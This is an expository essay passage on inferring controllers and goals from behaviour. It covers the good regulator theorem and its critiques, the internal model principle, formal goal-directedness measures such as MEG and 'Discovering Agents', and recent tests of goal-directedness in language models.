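Conant and Ashby's theorem is that in the simplest of the best regulators, the action R is a function of the system's state S, written R = h(S). They call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions correspond to the system's states.

Suppose an unheated room would settle at 10, 20 or 30°C, with equal probability, and the regulator can add 10 degrees, do nothing or remove 10 degrees.

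| Temperature without the regulator | Add 10 degrees | Do nothing | Remove 10 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 20°C | 10°C | 0°C |
| 20°C | 30°C | 20°C | 10°C |
| 30°C | 40°C | 30°C | 20°C |

The best regulator heats the cold room, leaves the middle one alone and cools the hot one. The outcome is always 20°C and the entropy is zero. If it heated the cold room only with probability one half, the outcome would be 10°C a sixth of the time, and the entropy would be 0.65 bits.

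The proof generalises this example. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another from the same state, it can lower the entropy by always choosing whichever outcome is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single outcome from each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, the regulator can use just one of them without doing any worse, and its action is then a function of the state.

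The paper's title claims more than this. If the room has two identical heaters and the regulator chooses between them at random, the room still always stays at 20°C, but the regulator's action is no longer a function of the state. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that such regulators needn't be models, and called them unnecessarily complex.

Their definition of a model is also very weak. A lid keeps the water in a barrel at the same level whether it rains or shines. The lid does the same thing in all weather, and a constant action still counts as a function of the state, so by this definition the lid is a model of the weather. Wentworth (2021) objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model of even a very complicated system. In his view, the theorem shows only that the best regulator behaves like one that works out the state of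 the system and then acts on it. It doesn't show that anything inside the regulator works out the state.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover a thermostat

Conant and Ashby said their theorem also applied to feedback, since information about a disturbance still reaches the regulator through the system. But a thermostat senses the outcome, which depends partly on its own heating. If the theorem's system, S, is the weather, the thermostat doesn't sense it. If S includes the room's temperature, the probabilities of S change with the regulator, but the proof keeps them fixed when comparing regulators.

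One reply is to divide time into steps, so that S is the current temperature, R is the heat supplied over the next minute, and Z is the temperature at the end of that minute. Kennaway rejects this because a thermostat has no time steps. Using steps seems reasonable for calculation, but the resulting "model" is just the rule that converts a temperature into an amount of heat, and nobody disputes that a thermostat has such a rule.

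The thermostat with a gain of 19 isn't optimal by the theorem's measure either. Suppose the cold night and the milder night are equally likely. With the thermostat, the room settles at 19.5°C or 19.8°C, and without it, at 10°C or 16°C. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases because there are two equally likely outcomes. Entropy ignores how far apart the outcomes are, so the thermostat makes no improvement by this measure.

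### When a regulator has to store a model

Wentworth begins his repairs by giving the regulator only partial information about the system. He also has it maximise expected utility, the average score of its outcomes, instead of minimising entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then acts on the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has observed. He wasn't sure whether this also held for minimising entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for an entropy-minimising regulator with imperfect knowledge.

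These versions still describe only how the regulator behaves. To reach a conclusion about its inside, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator receives some information, stores part of it, receives more information and then acts. He shows that what it stores must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's states under four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- It has to keep the earlier information until it acts.
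- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as possible.
- The later information can set many different tasks. If two earlier observations imply different probabilities, at least one of the tasks must call for different actions.

Suppose a caretaker reads a forecast in the morning that gives a 10%, 30% or 60% chance of frost, and leaves a note for a colleague in the evening. If the only task is to grit a path, and gritting costs a fifth of what an icy path would cost, gritting is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost is above 20%. The caretaker only has to write "grit" or "don't grit".

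Suppose the colleague may instead have to cover some plants, which costs half as much as losing them, and the caretaker doesn't know in the morning which task it will be. Covering the plants is worthwhile only if the chance of frost is above 50%. The note now has to distinguish all three forecasts, so it must contain the chance of frost or some code for it.

An observer who saw only the evening decisions could infer that the note contained at least this much. The condition about cost is needed only to show that the note contained nothing more. But a thermostat has a single task and can sense the temperature whenever it needs to, so this theorem gives no reason to expect a model inside it.

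### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, a theorem from control engineering, is easily confused with Conant and Ashby's theorem. Francis and Wonham (1976) proved the principle for linear systems, where effects are proportional to their causes and add together. They showed that a controller must use feedback from the controlled variable and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances if it is to remove the error completely for every disturbance of a given kind, and keep doing so when the system it controls changes slightly.

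"Model" here means a model of how the disturbance changes over time, not of the room. For a constant disturbance, the model can be very simple. Kennaway's integrating controller keeps its output constant when the error is zero, so it can keep cancelling steady cold without any error. The thermostat in the first section can't do this, so its room stayed half a degree too cold.

If the outdoor temperature falls by 1 degree an hour, the heating has to rise at the same rate. An integrating controller raises its output only while there is an error, so with a gain of 2 per hour the room stays half a degree too cold. The controller needs a second integrator to remove this error, so that its output can keep rising after the error is gone. It needs something inside it that oscillates once a day to cancel a regular daily cycle completely.

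An observer could look for this oscillator by suddenly stopping the cycle, for example by putting the whole house in a chamber at a constant temperature. The heating would keep rising and falling at first, and the room would get too warm at the hours when it used to be cold outside.

The principle applies only if the error disappears completely. A thermostat that contains no such copy can still make the error too small to measure if its gain is high enough. The principle also doesn't settle the argument about implicit models, since Kennaway could accept the mathematics and still decline to call an integrator a model of the weather.

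### Two theorems from 2025

Artificial life researchers, who build simple simulated creatures and robots, have produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, try to reconcile these examples with the idea that every good regulator has a model. They consider an agent and an environment that change in discrete steps and without randomness. An observer chooses a "good set" of acceptable states. The agent is a good regulator if some of these states form a set that the agent and environment never leave once they start in it.

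They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them appropriately as it senses more. These beliefs only list what is possible, without assigning probabilities. The result holds even if the agent is regulating its own body, and the beliefs are still about its surroundings.

For example, suppose a thermostat turns the heating off when the room warms to 21°C and on when it cools to 19°C. The temperature rises 1°C a minute with the heating on and falls 1°C a minute with it off. The observer can treat "on" as a belief that the room is at 19 or 20°C, and "off" as a belief that it is at 20 or 21°C. These beliefs are always true if the room starts at 19°C with the heating on.

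Virgo and colleagues say that a model in this sense may be trivial and depends on how an observer chooses to interpret the system, though real patterns in the system's behaviour make the interpretation possible. Their definition doesn't require the regulator to have any effect. By that definition, a brick in a cellar that stays at 12°C is a good regulator of the cellar's temperature, and an observer can interpret it as always believing that the cellar is at 12°C. The theorem therefore doesn't help an observer predict what is inside a box.

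Richens and colleagues (2025) reach a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. Their agent can see the complete state of its environment, which has a finite number of states and rules that don't change. It can be given many goals, including some that take several steps. If the agent achieves these nearly as often as the best possible agent would, an observer can estimate from its choices roughly how likely each action is to lead to each state. The estimates become more accurate as the agent masters longer goals.

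The method offers the agent something like a bet. Suppose the agent must try to light a stove ten times and can choose one of two goals: lighting it at least seven times, or lighting it six times or fewer. A competent agent will choose the more likely outcome, so its choice shows whether it treats the stove as reliable. Repeating the test with thresholds other than seven narrows down the probability that the stove lights.

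The result doesn't cover an agent whose goals are all one step away, and a thermostat has only one goal, so again the result doesn't conflict with Kennaway. It shows only that the information is somewhere in the agent and can be recovered from its choices. The agent needn't contain a separate part that anyone would recognise as a map.

### Where the box ends

An observer can correctly infer that a control system exists but place it in the wrong object. Suppose a house has a thermostat in the hall and a boiler in the basement, and the boiler contains a burner and a valve but nothing that senses room temperature. The boiler's output varies while the house stays at 20°C, so an observer who treats the boiler as the black box may wrongly conclude that it contains the controller.

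Breaking a control loop at any point stops control, so the house would get cold if someone disconnected the boiler, disconnected the thermostat or drained the radiators. Disconnecting the boiler therefore can't show that the boiler is the controller. Moving the parts is more informative. If someone moves the boiler to a house with no thermostat, it won't keep the temperature there steady. If they move the thermostat there instead and wire it to an electric heater, the temperature will become steady.

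When a car travels up and down hills at a constant 50 miles an hour, either the driver or cruise control may be holding the speed steady. Kennaway has an exercise about a cruise control that should switch off when the driver brakes but doesn't. If the driver brakes gently, the cruise control opens the throttle further and the speed stays the same. A roadside observer might think the driver wants to go at 50, when the driver is trying to slow down.

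The loop may also include someone who is rarely there. Suppose an engineer services the feedforward boiler every spring, asks whether the house was warm enough in winter and adjusts the settings. The boiler doesn't respond to the temperature of the house within a single winter, but over ten years the house, its occupants and the engineer form a feedback loop. When limescale builds up, the house will be too cold on winter nights until the engineer's next visit. How long the house takes to recover is a clue to where the correction comes from.

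Evolution can also produce fixed routines that look like control. Many mammals grow a thicker coat as the days get shorter, which keeps them warm because short days usually coincide with cold weather. If winters became colder but day length stayed the same, an animal that relied only on day length would grow the same coat as before. Natural selection might thicken the coat over many generations, but that correction would occur in the population, not in any one animal.

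Kennaway argued that a finished device works only through what its designer put into it, and doesn't repeat the designer's reasoning. Some readers replied that the device's success still depends on that reasoning. Both are right, because the designer's reasoning explains why a working device exists, while Kennaway was explaining how it works. An observer who wants to know what is in the box needs Kennaway's kind of explanation.

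### Inside the thermostat, the driver and the chess player

If a room stays at a steady temperature despite hidden heaters and limescale, the thermostat must sense the temperature, or something close to it, and control a supply of energy. If the room is always slightly too cold, and more so on colder nights, the heating is probably proportional to the error. If there is no lasting error, something in the controller probably acts as an integrator. Neither kind of controller needs a model of the house, and either could be a few simple parts or a computer.

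A driver who stays in lane through gusts of wind must be sensing the car's position on the road, because the wind isn't visible from inside the car. The driver needs no map to do this. The best route to the airport, however, depends on roads that are out of sight, so a driver going there needs information about them. That information needn't come from the driver's memory. The driver could be following road signs or directions from a phone, in which case the map was used by whoever put up the signs or is stored in the app.

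The observer could find out by taking away the phone, covering the signs and naming a new destination mid-journey. A driver who can still take efficient routes to any address must have stored a lot about how the streets connect. This roughly fits Wentworth's conditions, since the driver learned the streets earlier and the address determines the task. A driver who knows only the way to the airport could just follow a memorized list of turns.

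Kasparov's wins against different chess opponents show that his moves depend on theirs. He can't have memorised a move for every position, because there are more than 10⁴⁰ of them, so he must have some way of working out moves for positions he has never seen. But the wins don't show how far he looks ahead or how much he relies on recognising familiar patterns. Wentworth's theorem doesn't help much here, because the board shows nearly everything a player needs to know, leaving little to store between moves. Setting Kasparov unusual goals, such as forcing a draw or losing as quickly as possible, would reveal more about what he expects each move to lead to.

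Other people may also have done some of the work before the game. Top players prepare their openings in advance, often with helpers, so the first fifteen moves might come from a colleague's analysis. To find out how much Kasparov works out at the board, an observer could shuffle the back-row pieces before each game, which would make most of that preparation useless.

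## Formal tests for goal-seeking systems

An observer has to invent experiments for each case, such as shuffling the chess pieces, warming a sensor or closing a road. Researchers who study artificial agents have looked for a general way to calculate, from a system's behaviour, how likely it is to be pursuing a goal.

Most of their methods start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Taking the physical stance means predicting it from the laws of physics and the way the thing is built. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it, as it helped Yudkowsky on his ride to the airport.

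Describing a falling stone by a goal doesn't help, because "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the curve of its path unexplained, while Newton's laws predict the curve directly. A goal is more useful for describing the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move from the board position without looking ahead. A full mechanical description of that part would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. Dennett placed the thermostat at the borderline. "Heat when the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

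### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a probability. They describe a device by a rule that converts inputs into outputs, and an agent by a goal that it tries to reach. Let G be the probability of the observed moves averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M the probability averaged over all the rules. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

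Pr(agent) = G / (G + M)

Suppose an object moves one square at a time on an open five-by-five board of unmarked squares. An observer watches four runs, one from each corner, and all four end on the centre square.

| Start | Moves | Number of equally good moves towards the centre, at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | Right, right, down, down | 2, 2, 1, 1 |
| Top right | Left, down, left, down | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
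| Bottom left | Up, right, up, right | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| Bottom right | Up, up, left, left | 2, 2, 1, 1 |

All 16 moves bring the object closer to the centre. At ten steps it had two equally good moves, so an agent heading for the centre without making mistakes would produce this exact record with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Orseau and colleagues also allow for mistakes by averaging over every possible error rate, which here divides the probability by 17. If any of the 25 squares could have been the goal, the observer divides by 25 as well, and G comes to about 1 in 435,000. The other 24 squares fit the record so much worse that they add very little to G.

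In their experiments, a device chooses each move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. On this board the square in front is always empty, so only the last move matters. The record looks erratic from this point of view. After moving up, the object went right twice, left once and up once. If a device has been in the same situation n times and has four possible moves, the formula for that situation is:

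6 × (the factorials of the four counts, multiplied together) / (n + 3)!

After an upward move, this gives 6 × 2 / 5,040, or 1 in 420. Multiplying the figures for all five situations (one for each last move and one for the start of a run) gives an M of about 1 in 25 billion. The odds are therefore about 58,000 to 1 that the object is an agent.

These odds depend on which devices the observer considers. If the observer considers a device that senses which square it is on and follows a table with one move for each square, M rises to about 1 in 2.7 billion, and the odds in favour of an agent fall to about 6,000 to 1. If the object then kept repeating the same four runs, the table would become the better explanation by the 13th round, because an agent with two equally good moves should sometimes choose the other one. Runs from new squares would favour the agent again, as rides from new addresses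 did with the driver, because the earlier record doesn't show what the table contains for those squares.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on an object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. They rose to about 98,000 to 1 for an object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach and most of the moves still fitted the goal. An object that changed its destination halfway looked like an agent only if the calculation allowed for a change of goal.

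Two of their other results show how much the answer depends on the alternatives considered. The calculation has no third option, so it gave a 92% probability of being a device to an object that moved at random for 100 steps, although no simple rule described the movement well. It also classified an object that followed the walls as a device. That seems right, but "stay next to a wall" wasn't among the four possible goals, so the calculation could hardly have given another answer.

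Broadening the set of devices to include every possible computer program creates a different problem. Some of those programs contain a goal and a planner and behave exactly like agents, so the evidence for an agent can never exceed a fixed limit, set by the extra code needed to write a planner into a program. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by penalising programs that take a long time to run.

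### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe. The paper proposes instead to call a system an agent if it would behave differently on learning that its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

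The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it goes left, its chance is 30%. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, going left gives the 70% chance, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. If the experimenter also moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse should go right again.

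The experimenter has to keep each change in place over many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. A surprise on a single trial shows only what the mouse does under its existing rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish each quantity, such as the mouse's position, from the rule that determines it, such as how slippery the ice is. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Hold everything fixed except two items, change one of them and see whether the other responds. Draw an arrow if it does, and repeat this for every pair of quantities and rules.
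2. For each arrow from one rule to another, stop the quantity at the start of the arrow from affecting anything else. Check whether the rule at the end still responds.
3. Separately, stop the quantity at the end of the arrow from affecting anything else. Check whether its rule stops responding.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the quantity at its start as a goal and the quantity at its end as a decision.

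The mouse's rule for choosing a direction responds to both the ice and the placement of the cheese. If the experimenter instead hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was only a means to something else. The cheese affects nothing further in this example, so its arrow passes the first check. It also passes the second, because the mouse would stop responding to where the cheese usually was if its choice of direction made no difference. The procedure therefore labels the direction as the decision and the cheese as the goal.

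A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the unit on whenever the room is too cold. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent on its own, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one, because its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooling unit. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), because the training process adapts but the finished program usually doesn't.

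The test concerns the thermostat's rule rather than its output. In the limescale example, the thermostat calls for 11.7 units of heat on the cold night instead of 9.5 because the boiler is weaker. But it still calls for 19 units per degree of error, so its rule hasn't changed. This focus on the rule makes the definition much stricter than Kennaway's idea of a control system, and a box can fail the test while still containing the kind of controller he had in mind.

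The labels also depend on which quantities the experimenter includes. If nobody records the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as its goal. If a person and a robot work towards the same goal, the procedure will label all their decisions as those of a single agent.

### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness in this procedure. Someone first has to decide what counts as a rule. Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and always goes there. The mouse's behaviour is the same however the experimenter describes it, but the procedure's result is not. If the experimenter treats the side as an ordinary quantity, the mouse follows one unchanging rule, "go towards the cheese", and the procedure finds no agent. If the experimenter treats the side as a rule that the mouse adapts to,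 the procedure finds an agent.

They returned to Dennett's idea and asked how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It uses a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it meets the proposed goal. For a single decision with n options:

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln q(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

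q(a | s) = exp(β × u(a, s)) / (the sum of exp(β × u) over all n options)

Here s is the situation, a is the action the system took, u is the average utility that action leads to, and q is the probability the model gives to it. β is how reliably the model chooses good actions. When β is zero, the model chooses at random, and when β is infinite, it always chooses the best action. The observer uses whichever β predicts the system best, so a clumsy system can still score above zero. For a series of decisions, the observer adds the scores, and u includes the value of later steps.

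Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best β is ln 2, because the model then also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + ln 2, or 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that a system is goal-directed rather than random. Ten decisions by the perfect mouse are 1,024 times as likely if it is seeking the cheese as if it is moving at random. For ten decisions by the 80% mouse, the ratio is typically only about seven.

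The score is always zero for a goal that the system can't affect, so a mouse scores zero for any goal about the weather. It is also zero for a system that acts at random. But a system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the proposed goal is to perform those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

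### Tests on language models

Tests on language models have used other measures. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, gave models a goal and asked how fully they used their abilities to reach it. Their score compares three levels of performance:

GD = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, so two blocks picked at random make a 15 cm tower on average. Suppose a model could average 16.8 cm by measuring as carefully as it can, which is 1.8 cm better than random. If its towers actually average 16.2 cm, they are only 1.2 cm better than random, and its score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. Because the score is relative to the model's own ability, a model that measures poorly can still score 1 by doing its best.

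The model can measure each block as often as it likes, with a random error of about 10% per measurement. One measurement of a 9 cm block is typically off by 0.9 cm, but the average of nine is off by only about 0.3 cm. The researchers first tested how well each model measured a block when that was its only task, then used the result to estimate how well it could do in the larger task. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random distractions or actions that went wrong.

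The study tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks (three, four and five). Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and went ahead, even though its output included a note that it should probably measure again. No model reached a full score on the tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that chance might explain the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

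The experiment starts from a known goal, so it doesn't test whether an observer could have inferred that goal. A low score also doesn't show that a model had no goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, and a model with the goal of finishing quickly would take fewer measurements.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on grids like the board above. The model saw the whole grid as text and had to reach a marked square one move at a time. The tests covered five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten runs on each grid. The model chose an optimal move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. But rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping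 the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on a fixed sequence of moves.

They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and the model took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key. With about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

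These runs don't distinguish between a model that wants keys, as an observer who hadn't read the instructions might conclude, and one that has learned that keys are usually useful. An observer could test this by offering the model keys in many settings where they never open anything and seeing whether it stops seeking them.

Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model with probes, which are small programs trained to read information from its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A probe can help explain failures that look aimless from outside. For example, a model whose map puts the goal one square off may walk straight to the wrong square, much as a thermostat beside a candle responds to the candle's heat instead of the room's temperature.

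### Many goals for one behaviour

Any record of behaviour fits many goals, and all these methods have to deal with this problem. Ng and Russell pointed it out in 2000 while studying how to infer an agent's rewards from its actions. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Any record also fits the goal of making exactly the recorded moves. MEG gives the zero reward a score of zero, because an agent with nothing to gain is as unpredictable as a random one. To exclude the goal of making the recorded moves, the observer has to define goals by results, not actions.

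Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that the problem is worse if the system might be irrational. A thermostat might have the goal of keeping the room at 20°C and always choose the best action. It might instead have the goal of keeping the room as far from 20°C as possible and always choose the worst action, or have no goal and follow a rule. All three descriptions predict the same heating in all conditions, so no experiment on the thermostat's behaviour can separate them. Choosing the simplest description doesn't settle it either, because the first two differ by little more than two minus signs. MEG also gives these two the same score, because reversing the sign of a utility function doesn't change the score.

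There is a controller with the same reference under all three descriptions. In each, the heating offsets the cold and the room stays near 20°C, which is all that Kennaway claims in that sentence. The only doubt is whether the thermostat wants that result, and Kennaway's inference doesn't depend on the answer.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internal probes give a general way to tell a goal from a more finely specified version of it. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Researchers train a probe on examples they have already sorted, so the probe reflects their view of what the goals are. For example, in a study that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier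 to recognise goal-directed models by treating models trained with sparse rewards as goal-directed.

An observer who picks the goal that best predicts a system's actions may infer one that is too narrow, as an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows. A simulated agent crossed a grid beside a cliff to reach a goal area, always choosing the best moves. The agent's true goal scored 37.8 as a predictor of its moves when the area was one square, but only 18.9 when it was four squares, because more ways of behaving would have reached the area. The researchers then used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the agent, and found one that scored 35.4. The agent always went to the nearest squares of the area, so "reach those squares" predicted its moves better than its true goal did.

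"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves that a system's MEG score can't be higher for a distant goal than for a step on the way to it. Suppose the driver's turns affect whether a passenger catches a flight only through the car's arrival time. The driver will then score at least as high for the arrival time as for catching the flight, even if he cares only about the flight.

More experiments can narrow the choice, as they did in the Test for the Controlled Variable. If the observer offers two pieces of cheese, a mouse that wants a particular piece will behave differently from one that wants any cheese. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the agent always acts optimally and that the observer can design the environments it acts in. They doubt that language models meet these assumptions.

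Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively seems too strong. Two observers who agree on the possible goals and the situations to test will calculate the same MEG score, just as two people who agree on a variable will calculate the same stability factor. Their argument does show that the score depends on those choices. But it doesn't rule out a controller in the mouse, because a mouse that finds its way round every obstacle to the cheese is controlling something, whichever description of the goal is right.

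### Doubts about the controller itself

Other problems do affect whether the observer can infer a controller. MEG doesn't account for sensing or the source of energy. Suppose an observer treats a ball rolling left or right in a bowl as making a decision, with the goal of getting closer to the bottom. The ball always rolls toward the bottom, so it scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. The table compares the methods on this and other cases, including a thermostat that only switches the heating on or off.

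| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Device | Not an agent | Maximum score |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Not an agent without its designers | Maximum score |
| Object moving at random | Device | Not an agent | Zero |
| Mouse that learns where the cheese usually is | Agent, given enough moves | Agent | High score |

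Kennaway's observer needs a method that separates the thermostat from both the ball and the random object, and none of these methods does. MEG separates the thermostat from the random object but not from the ball. The method in *Discovering Agents* groups all three together. The comparison of agents with devices comes closest, but only because it leaves the thermostat undecided. To find a controller that doesn't learn, the observer still has to disturb the variable, look for a sensor and trace the energy.

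The methods can also miss a controller, just as the observer who recorded only the car's speed did. If a system is directed towards something the observer didn't record, its MEG score may be close to zero, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't mean that a system lacks it. A system may also fail because it lacks the necessary abilities, like the language model on the larger grids. Everitt and colleagues' score corrects for this, but only when the observer can test those abilities separately.

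Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. MEG gives the mouse a score of zero, which correctly reflects the lack of evidence either way in the record, though Rajcic and Søgaard consider the example a problem for the definition. Putting cheese in the grid would make it possible to test whether the mouse is searching for it.

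The example of two mice after the same cheese is harder. If each mouse responds to the other, an observer can't treat one as merely part of the other's surroundings, like the weather outside a house. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. As the number of possible decisions grows, the best strategy for both quickly becomes too hard to compute. This computational difficulty doesn't show that either mouse lacks a goal. An experimenter could remove one mouse and watch the other, but this would no longer reveal whether it had been bluffing.
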